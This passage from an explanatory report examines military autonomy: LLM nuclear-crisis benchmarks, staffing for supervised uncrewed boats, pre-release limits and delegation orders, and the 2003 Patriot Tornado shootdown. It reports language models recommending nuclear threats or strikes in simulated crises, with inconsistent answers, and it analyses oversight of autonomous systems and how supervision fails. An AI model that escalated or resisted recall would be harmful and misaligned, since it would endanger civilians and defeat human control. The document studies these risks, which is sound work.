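*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models separate questions instead of running a game. Eight models answered 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios five times each, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. The models chose one or the other in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect the countries' real policies.

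The gap between the 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games, and the two players in an average game had about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one nuclear use. Differences in rules and scenarios probably explain much of the remaining gap, especially as GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

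The instability that Jensen and colleagues found may matter more to planners than the averages. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Answers can also vary with the language of the prompt. Touchent (2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*) gave nine models the same position in a game between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state and varied only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A staff that tried a language-model planner once and liked its plan would therefore know little about what it would do the next time.

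### What a simulated crisis cannot show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models but little about how people would behave in a crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible, but training texts alone don't easily explain League and Dawson's first two versions, since those players presumably drew on similar material and still found a way out.

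Running one model a thousand times gives a precise measure of that model, including whatever bias it has, as League and Dawson point out, so more runs would not make these games a forecast. No two countries have fought a nuclear war against each other, so there is no real case to compare the results with. Human players have limits too, because they know nobody will die and tend to act more readily than real leaders. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so their 43% does not show whether experts would be more consistent.

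Another difference is that the models were choosing national strategy, while the boats' software divides the boats among three tasks. Wood and colleagues' warning about applying criticisms of one kind of military AI to another is therefore relevant here. A planner that adds up weighted gains has not learned from books on deterrence, and it will not take a gamble as a deadline approaches unless the weighted gains favour it. However, the neighbour's radar operators would see the same boats approaching whichever kind of software was aboard.

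## How many people do autonomous systems need, and in which jobs?

If the eight uncrewed boats each carried ten sailors instead, they would need 80 people at sea, and a year-round patrol would need a second set of crews, making 160. Without crews, the boats still need people ashore to supervise and repair them, update their software and study what their sensors record. The reduction in staff depends on how many boats one supervisor can handle and how many other people the fleet needs.

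### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of autonomous systems that one person can supervise effectively. Researchers estimate it from two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use it as a measure of a robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put things right. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from the usual formula:

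Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each boat can run alone for 14 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. Fan-out is 14 ÷ 2 + 1 = 8, so one person can supervise all eight boats. While the first boat runs alone, the supervisor spends 2 minutes on each of the other seven, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

This schedule keeps the supervisor busy every minute of the watch. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and staying below that level would limit the supervisor to five boats. Also, if two boats need help at once, one has to wait, and a boat may wait longer still if nobody has noticed its problem.

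Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time. If each boat waits 5 minutes, fan-out falls to 14 ÷ (2 + 5) + 1 = 3, and the fleet needs three supervisors. Each boat spends 7 minutes in every 21 waiting or getting help, so a supervisor with three boats has an average of one needing attention at any moment, compared with nearly three for a supervisor with eight.

Somebody also has to be on watch at night and at weekends. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed at all times takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for leave, illness and training.

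| Assumption | Boats per supervisor | Supervisors on watch | Staff for a year-round watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 minutes alone, 2 minutes of attention | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| The same, with the supervisor busy at most 70% of the time | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| The same times, with each boat also waiting 5 minutes | 3 | 3 | 15 |

Three people could cover each post in eight-hour watches for a single six-day mission, but a navy that patrols the strait all year could not keep up that schedule for long.

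### What makes a machine wait

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulation in which twelve people, mostly serving officers or officer trainees, each supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft followed planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. In most versions, participants also told the aircraft when to arm and fire. In the most automated version, the software did this itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds, a form of command by negation.

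Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds for help when the participant was busy with another one, and more than four minutes when the participant had not realised they needed it. Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% in the most automated version and by as much as 67% in the others. One version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

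Only three people used each version, and none had operated real drones, so the percentages are rough. The difference between the two kinds of waiting is more useful for deciding how many supervisors to hire. If the boats' five-minute wait came from queues, three supervisors would shorten the queues and might each handle more than three boats. If the wait came from unnoticed problems, extra staff might help less, because people also lose track of a situation when they have too little to do.

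Software that reprioritises should lengthen neglect time, because the boats can deal with more by themselves. If neglect time doubled to 28 minutes, fan-out would rise to 28 ÷ (2 + 5) + 1 = 5, and two supervisors would be enough. But a supervisor who comes back after 28 minutes may find a boat on a different task and have to work out why. If this raises interaction time from 2 minutes to 6, fan-out is about 3.5, and the fleet needs three supervisors again.

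The formula also assumes that the vehicles are independent. Boats that share out tasks by auction affect one another, so their supervisors' work arrives in bursts. A navy that staffed the watch for an average hour would have too few people during a burst, such as on the night of the possible mine.

### The people behind each machine

Most of the people who keep a drone flying do jobs other than piloting it. In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported that, according to the US Air Force, it took at least 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours and 300 for the larger Global Hawk. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 per mission. A pilot and a sensor operator controlled the Predator at any one time, while others maintained it, handled take-offs and landings or analysed its video.

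The comparison is unfair to the drone, because a fighter's mission usually lasts only a few hours. But it suggests that automating the flying would save only a small part of the total staff. The Air Force aimed to have ten crews for each round-the-clock patrol, according to a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government. Ten crews of two would be about 20 of the 168 people. Ten crews per patrol also means ten people for each post, twice the five assumed for the boats. At that ratio, the boats would need 30 supervisors instead of 15.

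The US Navy assigned too few sailors to its littoral combat ship, relying on automation and contractors ashore to manage with a core crew of 40. The GAO reported that sailors on an early deployment slept about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight. The Navy added ten people. An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to fix a leaking pipe. The Defiant, an experimental ship built for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, has no living quarters, so its designers had to make it reliable enough to go for long periods without repairs.

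When the Air Force chose a base for its first unit of Collaborative Combat Aircraft in 2025, it said the unit would need substantially fewer people than units with other aircraft. Fighter pilots have to fly often to stay in practice, which wears out aircraft and makes work for mechanics, whereas a semi-autonomous jet can stay in the hangar, ready to fly. The saving is plausible in peacetime, but in a war the jets would fly as often as they were needed, and the unit would have to find more mechanics.

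In Ukraine, one pilot usually flies one attack drone at a time, often with a navigator and someone who prepares the explosives. A Ukrainian officer whose unit used swarm software from the company Swarmer told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that three people could run a mission that would otherwise take nine. These missions typically involved three drones, so the team still had one person per drone.

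*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven, the Pentagon's software for helping people choose targets, performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 20 don't include the people who built and maintain the software or those who operate the sensors that supply its data.

An armed force that needs fewer people for each machine will not necessarily shrink, because it may buy more machines or move people to other jobs. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more than $1 billion in extra funding for uncrewed vessels in the annual defence bill. The same bill would add 40,100 active-duty troops across the five services, including 12,000 in the Navy. Troop numbers depend on many things besides autonomy, but the senators evidently did not expect the new vessels to let the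 Navy shrink soon.

### From the helm to the test range

People who would have steered the boats or stood watch on them move into supervision and maintenance. Other jobs involve no contact with the boats at sea. Analysts label sonar recordings so the software can learn to tell a mine from an anchor. Testers check each new version of the software before it is installed on the boats, and if the boats carry weapons, lawyers review them.

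Much of this work takes about the same effort for 80 boats as for eight, because every boat runs the same software. Suppose it occupies 100 people. With 15 supervisors, the fleet of eight needs 115 people, compared with 160 sailors for the crewed version. A fleet of 80 would need 135 supervisors, with 27 on watch at a time, for a total of 235 people, compared with 1,600 sailors. These numbers are invented and leave out mechanics, whom both versions need, but they suggest that autonomy reduces staffing far more in a large fleet than in a small one, unless each new boat comes with its own software.

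The new jobs need people who can read a fault log or design a test, and armed forces have begun to create careers for them. In 2024 the US Navy created an enlisted career, robotics warfare specialist, for sailors who operate and maintain uncrewed systems. In late 2025 the US Army announced a career field for AI officers. Ukraine went further in 2024 by making its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military.

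A separate career path can keep specialists in service by letting them earn promotion without leaving their speciality. Keeping them matters because civilian employers want the same skills. The Senate committee's bill would also let certain Navy and Marine Corps chief warrant officers, who are senior technical experts, serve longer.

The bill would also permit the Pentagon to set up a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services in one region or for one function, such as cyber operations. A four-star general would lead the new command, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

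Such a command could set common training standards and give robotics specialists a powerful advocate. It could also take control of the boats away from the people who know the strait. If the regional commander wants to give the mine search more weight but the robotics command controls the software, someone has to decide which of them may change the weighting. The Pentagon could avoid this by having the new command train and equip the teams, then hand them to regional commanders.

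### How future commanders would learn

Naval officers learn judgement partly by standing night watches. A junior officer decides whether to wake the captain about an approaching ship, and hears the next morning if the decision was poor. Eight crewed boats would give eight young officers an early command, whereas the uncrewed fleet would have three people at a time working at screens, some of whom might never have handled a boat in bad weather.

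*From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, warns that relying on AI can erode people's cognitive skills until they are too difficult to regain when needed. The team ashore would need those skills when the software failed, so it would have to practise them beforehand.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow points to airlines as an industry that has handled automation well. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a War College podcast with Paul Lushenko and Adam Henschke, he says that good training teaches people to consider that their instruments may be wrong. They also have to keep practising without the automation, or they will not be able to check its output. For the boats, this might mean having supervisors regularly plan a patrol by hand and spend part of each year at sea.

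Lushenko, who teaches at the college, described an exercise there in which one group of students planned without AI, a second used it to look for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start. After discussing the exercise, the groups concluded that experience enabled people to recognise bad output. The students were mostly senior officers who had gained their experience before such tools existed, so the exercise does not show how a lieutenant would acquire it now. Lushenko proposes that officers at each rank learn to plan without AI before they use it. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* similarly recommends that European academies limit automation and give priority to fieldcraft.

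Some junior work teaches very little, and losing it would be a benefit. *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, by the American think tank SCSP, reports that company commanders work 12 hours or more a day and suggests giving routine administration to AI. An officer freed from paperwork could spend more time training soldiers. But SCSP also thinks that AI may have its greatest effect in wartime, on tasks such as gathering information and choosing targets. Those tasks are much better practice for command than paperwork is. The wartime part of SCSP's survey of combat officers included only eight from the infantry and two from the artillery, all recruited through LinkedIn.

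Simulators can replace some of the lost experience and give more practice with rare events. A lieutenant might come across one suspected mine in a whole career at sea, while a simulator could provide 50 in a month, including false alarms such as anchors. Simulators are less effective at teaching people to make decisions while frightened and responsible for a crew.

Teaching people about AI may also help. Kahn and colleagues gave a target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with members of the public of similar age and education. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets were less than half as likely to be misled by a mistaken recommendation. The survey cannot prove that the cadets' education made the difference, or show how they will perform after ten years of relying on such software. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon to assess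 how AI affects essential fighting skills and to put a senior official in charge of the work.

### Taking direction from a machine

Autonomy may also change who directs whom. Military planners often imagine people directing teams of machines, which the American analyst Paul Scharre called centaur warfighting, after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke instead expect software to make the decisions and people to carry them out, an arrangement they compare to the minotaur, which had a bull's head and a human body. This is plausible where planning is easier to automate than physical work. Software can already divide a search among 50 soldiers, but a robot that could search a house as well as they do would be much harder to build.

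It could happen in the strait almost by accident. Suppose a crewed patrol boat joins the eight, and its captain agrees to let the software assign it tasks. If the patrol boat is closest to the possible mine, it may win the auction, and the software will send its crew to investigate. Unless the planners gave the crew's safety a separate weight, the calculation would treat the boat as if its crew of ten were not aboard.

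*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) measured trust in and support for such arrangements among senior American officers attending two war colleges. Each officer read about one way of using AI and rated both from one to five. Officers who read about AI making strategy under machine oversight trusted it 18.8% less than those who read a neutral version. Support was highest for minotaur warfare, at about 6.5% above the neutral version, and officers supported it more than they trusted it.

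Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to back forms of warfare that they do not believe in. A simpler explanation may be that the article describes machine oversight in two ways, first as weapons that people barely supervise and later as machines controlling soldiers. An officer might approve of a drone that needs little supervision and still object to taking orders from one. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports another experiment with war college officers, who trusted AI more when it was non-lethal and precise and people kept some control.

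Senior officers would seldom take directions from machines themselves. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, therefore surveyed future junior officers, whom earlier research had often assumed would trust AI. Kahn and colleagues describe this line of work as finding that people trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". In the podcast, Lushenko added that training could lead cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare. That is not entirely reassuring, since training can increase trust in a system without improving the system. Henschke similarly distinguished trusting a machine from the machine deserving that trust.

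Civilians may mind computers giving orders to soldiers more than the soldiers do. Sparrow imagines someone asking a soldier at a checkpoint what he is doing there, and the soldier answering, "A computer told me to be here". Sparrow thinks this answer would do a lot of damage to an army trying to win over an occupied population.

Soldiers already follow instructions from people they never meet, such as the air tasking order. But a pilot who thinks that order is mistaken can question it, and a person will answer. The patrol boat's crew would likewise need an officer to call, and permission to decline the task if the call does not get through. The software could then treat the refusal like a breakdown and offer the task to the next boat.

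## What must a commander settle before the system is released?

The crew of a patrol boat can decline a task that the software assigns, but the eight uncrewed boats have nobody aboard to object. When their radio link fails, people can influence them only through the limits, weights and instructions they set before the boats left port. Some oversight therefore has to happen before release, though people disagree about how much can be done then.

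### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Anyone who switches on an autonomous weapon accepts some uncertainty about what it will hit, where and when, because something in its surroundings triggers the attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, concludes that the user needs "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and real influence over how it works. The study sorts the available controls into three groups.

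A commander can limit the type of target a weapon attacks, the area and time in which it operates, and the amount of explosive it uses, and can require a fail-safe that makes it stop, return or destroy itself if it strays outside those limits. The choice of target affects how long the commander's judgement will remain sound. A warship is a military target by nature and will still be one in an hour, but a bridge is a lawful target only while destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

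Other controls apply to the area where the system operates. Navies declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio, and armies put up fences and signs. These measures can fail badly. Warning signs around minefields did not keep civilians safe, and in 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

The remaining controls let people supervise the weapon and intervene. These controls require a working link, a display that people can understand, enough time to act and enough staff. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Eight boats with one sonar each would therefore need 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 people on watch, while the earlier fan-out estimates gave three at most. The formula doesn't account for how much a vehicle can do by itself, so 17 is probably too many for boats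 that mostly steer themselves.

In most situations, Boulanin and colleagues expect commanders to need all three groups, and to rely more on the others when one is weak. If an enemy can jam the link, supervision is weaker, so the commander has to set tighter limits or find emptier waters. The commander can't clear the strait of ferries, but can arrange for the ferry company to hold its morning sailing whenever a boat broadcasts a mine warning. This would remove much of the danger that made the boats' decision so hard, without changing how they set priorities, but an enemy could then stop the ferries with a few dummy mines.

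### Kate Devitt's advance control directive

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders write an advance control directive for periods when an autonomous system will be out of contact, too fast for people to follow or too slow to hold their attention. It would resemble the advance care directives that patients began to write in the 1970s, mostly to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life. Doctors and relatives use those directives once the patient can no longer decide.

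Most of the preparation happens before anyone signs off on the release. The commander rehearses the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists, at a speed people can follow. They slow down a cyber defence that would be over in an instant, and might compress a six-day patrol into an afternoon. The commander sees what the system does, changes its limits and runs the simulation again.

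Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the directive. For the boats, it would describe their range, sensors and weaknesses, the weather they can work in, the tasks they may do and the laws that apply. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the people who instruct the boats. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged boats and the records the boats must keep.

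The commander's directive should also cover inaction. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel near a stranded boat full of civilians, which it could help only by revealing its position. A commander who leaves this case out of the directive has still made a decision about those civilians, probably without realizing it.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Advance care directives have had some use, for example with dementia patients, but much evidence shows that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what eventually happens. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to functions they have planned for, and that a machine will not depart from the agreement. This deals with only part of the problem, because conditions in the strait can still change after the boats are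 restricted, and strict adherence to a directive is an advantage only while the directive fits those conditions.

The comparison also fails because a patient makes choices about their own body, while a commander who signs the directive is choosing for the supply ship's crew and the ferry passengers, who have not consented. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders risk less than patients do, and replies that they risk blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having had a part in serious harm. These risks may make commanders careful, but they do not amount to consent from the people affected, so the directive is still an order, prepared with unusual thoroughness.

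An advance medical directive carries more legal weight when the patient has had several well-informed conversations with experts, and misleading information can undermine its validity. By the same standard, a commander who has read only the manufacturer's brochure does not know enough to authorise the system's release.

### Control without watching

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group that called in 2013 for such control over "individual attacks". Read strictly, this requires a person to be involved in each attack as it happens. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, calls this a disguised ban on autonomous weapons, because a weapon that always needs such involvement can never operate autonomously. The standard would also prohibit systems that few people object to, such as missile defences that fire too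 quickly for anyone to approve each shot.

Wood argues that people can control a weapon through the limits they set before releasing it. For example, an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration might be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when enemy tanks are out but farmers are not. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it fires, and load a list of markings it must never attack. Each limit reduces what the weapon might do. If the remaining actions are what the commander wanted, the weapon is carrying out the commander's will, even though nobody is watching.

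Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules for firing, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. On this view, control requires people only in the policy loop, but they must know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field because their users could not meet this condition.

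The argument is persuasive for short, confined attacks. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell, and nobody concludes that they have lost control of their gun. But Wood's argument depends partly on separating control over a weapon from control over the outcome. On Wood's account, a person who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun but uses that control with gross negligence. If so, a commander can have control and still release a weapon recklessly. Knowing that a commander has control is then less reassuring, and the argument is mainly about whether the limits were good enough.

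### When circumstances change after release

A house that soldiers are using may be a lawful target, but it can stop being one when they leave. The law requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. Boulanin and colleagues consider an autonomous weapon's attack to begin when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in its area that fits the target description. The commander's assumptions at activation therefore have to hold until the weapon stops.

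Wood rightly replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, but the risk grows with time. Suppose a plan rests on three independent assumptions, each with a 5% chance of failing on any given day. The chance that at least one fails is about 0.3% over half an hour and about 60% (1 − 0.95¹⁸) over six days. Wood accepts that longer missions need more precautions and that responsible use will require narrow limits on time and place, which the eight boats lack.

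As one precaution, a commander can tie a permission to the fact that justifies it. For example, the weight the system gives to escorting a supply ship can fall once the ship has unloaded. This works for facts that a sensor can detect or someone can broadcast. A boat cannot detect that diplomats reached an agreement that morning, so permissions that depend on politics need an expiry time instead.

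Another is to vary the amount of supervision with the mission. Boulanin and colleagues adapt a scale from work by Daniele Amoroso and others:

- A person considers the target before every use of force.
- The system lists possible targets and a person chooses.
- The system chooses and a person must approve.
- The system chooses and attacks unless a person stops it.

Full release, with no chance to intervene, is less strict than any level on this scale. Some scholars would make the two strictest levels the default and let states agree on exceptions based on the weapon's target, where it is used, and how predictably it behaves. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles might need just a supervisor with a veto. A weapon sent against a target that people chose during planning might need someone to confirm that nothing has changed. These scholars would allow full release only where the limits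 on time and area are so tight that a person is still clearly choosing the target.

The same weapon can need different supervision in different wars. Britain's Brimstone missile could search an area for armoured vehicles by itself, but the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit this. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person mark the target with a laser.

Varying the level of human control by mission makes more sense than applying one rule to all of them, but a mission can change category halfway through. An autonomous boat that is alone at dawn may be among fishing boats by noon. Strict supervision also requires a working communications link. A weapon that cannot get approval should usually hold its fire, but a boat that stops searching for mines because nobody answers may put a ferry at risk. Commanders therefore need to consider the harm from inaction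 when they choose the level of control.

A commander can exercise meaningful control before an attack instead of during it if the attack is brief, the area is confined and the commander understands the weapon. Limits set in port are not enough for boats that will spend six days among ferries. The boats also need permissions that expire and contact with people whenever the communications link allows it.

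### Testing, legal review and doing both again

Limits are only useful if the system keeps to them and the commander knows what it does within them. Testers check both. They cannot try every situation, so they look for the conditions in which performance gets worse. In user trials, the intended supervisors then try the screens they will use. In the boats' trials, the team ashore might need ten minutes to work out why a boat had changed task. The navy could then redesign the display or allow fewer changes.

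A legal weapons review assesses whether armed forces could lawfully use a weapon in some or all circumstances. It also gives an early indication of how much human control the weapon needs. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, distinguish this review, which the United States has carried out since 1974, from the senior policy review for autonomous weapons and from testing. All three draw on much of the same evidence. The weapons reviews would not normally apply to unarmed boats, so if the boats are unarmed, more of the assessment has to come from testing.

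A software update can make that evidence out of date. Armed forces have good reason to retrain software on fresh battlefield data, because the enemy changes its equipment and tactics. But a small change in the data can alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing one version can take longer than building the next.

Some updates are riskier than others. If planners change the weight of the mine search, an engineer can calculate which decisions will change. The effects of retraining the sonar software are harder to predict, because it may shift thousands of estimates at once. If the new version gives a lower estimate of what a closer look at an object would reveal, the gain from searching may fall below the loss from leaving the escort, and the boat will now stay with the supply ship. Its priorities will have changed even though nobody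 changed the weights or the rules. After retraining, testers should therefore repeat the tests of priorities as well as those of the sonar. If the boats are armed, lawyers should at least check whether their earlier conclusions still hold.

Wood and Hamilton want review to run alongside development, because a fault found at the end may mean reworking every later version built on it. They suggest placing military lawyers and operational advisers inside companies to give advice on request. This should catch some problems early. But an adviser who has helped shape a design for two years may find it hard to reject, so somebody else should make the final decision.

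### Widening authority in stages

Commanders give an officer more authority as they see more of the officer's judgement, and they could treat software similarly. At first the boats' software might only record which changes it would have made while people assigned the tasks. Later it could propose changes and wait for approval, then make them unless the team ashore objected, and eventually make some of them on its own. After each operation, planners can use the results to revise the simulations and the next directive, as Devitt suggests.

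A good record takes a long time to build. The underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay responded correctly in all six of its trials in the water, but a vehicle that chose wrongly 39% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, testers would need about 300 correct decisions in a row. If the boats made one important change of task each day, that would take 50 six-day missions, and the navy would almost certainly update the software before then.

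The navy can save some of the work by recording every situation the boats meet and running it through each new version of the software. If the new version makes the same choice, the old version's record still has some value. If the choice differs, a person should find out why, and the boats should again require human permission for that kind of decision.

A record of good decisions is also evidence mainly about decisions of the same kind. Three hundred good choices of route are almost no evidence that the fleet can judge when a boat should leave the supply ship, so the commander should widen its authority one kind of decision at a time. Choices made under supervision also don't show how the fleet behaves when its link fails. The team could test this by sending the boats no messages for a night while a crewed ship follows them, ready to step in.

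### A delegation order for the eight boats

The invented order below opens with the commander's intent, which is to keep supplies and civilian traffic moving for six days. Four boats start on escort, two search for mines and two watch shipping. Before they leave, the commander makes the arrangement with the ferry company, gives the supply ship's captain a copy of the order and tells the neighbouring navy what signal the boats will broadcast when they change task.

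| Kind of change | While the link works | When the link fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boats may make it alone | Choose routes and speeds, point sensors, and swap boats between tasks if the number on each task stays the same | The same, with a log of every change |
| Boats must report it | Move one boat to another task, keeping at least three on escort and one on each other task. The team ashore may reverse the move | The same, with the report sent when the link returns |
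| Boats need approval | Cut the escort to two, enter the stretch of ferry channel near the neighbour's naval base, or go to a vessel in distress | Two named escorts may leave to examine a suspected mine anywhere in the ferry channel, unless a boat has detected an armed vessel in the past hour. One boat that is not on escort may go to a vessel in distress. Everything else waits |
| Forbidden | Leave fewer than two working boats with the supply ship before it has unloaded, go within two miles of the naval base, or alter the weights and limits | Still forbidden |
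| Permissions that lapse | All of them, at the end of the sixth day | After 12 hours without contact, boats stay out of the stretch near the naval base, and one of the boats watching shipping returns to radio range |

Suppose the link has been down for three hours when sonar picks up the object in the channel. The two named boats leave, two stay with the supply ship, and the fleet broadcasts both the mine warning and the signal that it has changed tasks. The ferry company delays its morning sailing. The boats still choose without contacting the commander, but the commander has already accepted a smaller escort for this reason, and the supply ship's captain knows it might happen.

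The order names the two boats so that all four escorts do not leave at once when messages are being lost. The exception for armed vessels makes the permission depend on the supply ship being in no immediate danger, an assumption the boats can check.

If the link has been down for 13 hours and the object is near the naval base, the boats may only broadcast the warning. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the link and dropping a dummy mine, but that would probably delay a ferry rather than cause a confrontation with the neighbour. The commander also has to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. If only two boats are still working and a fishing boat calls for help, under this order both stay with the supply ship and relay the call by radio. Another commander might reasonably send one to help, but would have to change the rule against leaving fewer than two with the ship.

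The team should rehearse the order before using it. Devitt describes a tool, still in development, that adds late messages and false sensor readings to a simulated battle. This is a good way to find rules that work only when everyone has the facts. The team should also practise taking authority back. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, recommend such rehearsals for government departments that use AI agents, including measuring how long an agent takes to stop after its authority is withdrawn. For the boats, the team could send a recall at an unannounced hour and time how long the last boat takes to turn round. If it takes two hours with a working link, the commander may want wider margins around the naval base.

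## Can a human supervisor catch a bad decision in time?

While the radio works, the team ashore can reverse some of the boats' changes of task and must approve others. To stop a bad change, a supervisor has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and send an order early enough for the boats to carry it out. The supervisor also needs a working link, because they can't notice a change without hearing from the boats.

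### Six minutes in the strait

Suppose the software has just moved one of the four escort boats to the mine search, as the commander's order allows. An unidentified craft then turns towards the supply ship from 4 nautical miles away at 40 knots. It will arrive in 6 minutes (4 ÷ 40 = 0.1 hours). If an alert takes 2 minutes to deal with, one supervisor can handle this comfortably.

But one change of task often causes others, so several alerts may come at once. If four come together, the supervisor finishes reviewing the third just as the craft arrives, and the fourth 2 minutes too late. The most important alert may not be at the top of the list, so the supervisor may have to open all four to find it.

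The supervisor also has to act before the craft arrives, because the boat that left the escort needs time to get back. If it is a mile away and makes 20 knots, the return takes 3 minutes, so the supervisor has to recall it within the first 3 minutes. Of the four alerts, only the first leaves time for that. With a second supervisor, two would.

All this assumes that the supervisor starts straight away. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the average wait for unnoticed problems was more than four minutes. A wait that long would leave less than two minutes before the craft reached the ship.

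Air defence crews have struggled for decades to catch bad decisions in time. Bode (2025) explains in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that designers began automating air defences in the 1960s because people could not react fast enough to low-flying missiles. Operators now have little to do until they suddenly have seconds to decide, and they may not understand what a complex system is doing. Some of the best-documented failures involved American Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

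### The British Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led a review of the crews' performance after the 2003 accidents. When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews were told not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Its apparent success led the Army to trust it.

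Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and launched a missile that killed the pilot and navigator.

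The British inquiry found several causes, listed in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types used worldwide, although the Iraqi threat was much narrower, and the descending Tornado met those criteria.

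The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so it lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was working on its own.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds, perhaps counting from a later point. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado because of its changing path. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their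 procedures and rules of engagement. Human supervision is therefore no safeguard when supervisors follow training that teaches them to agree with the system.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

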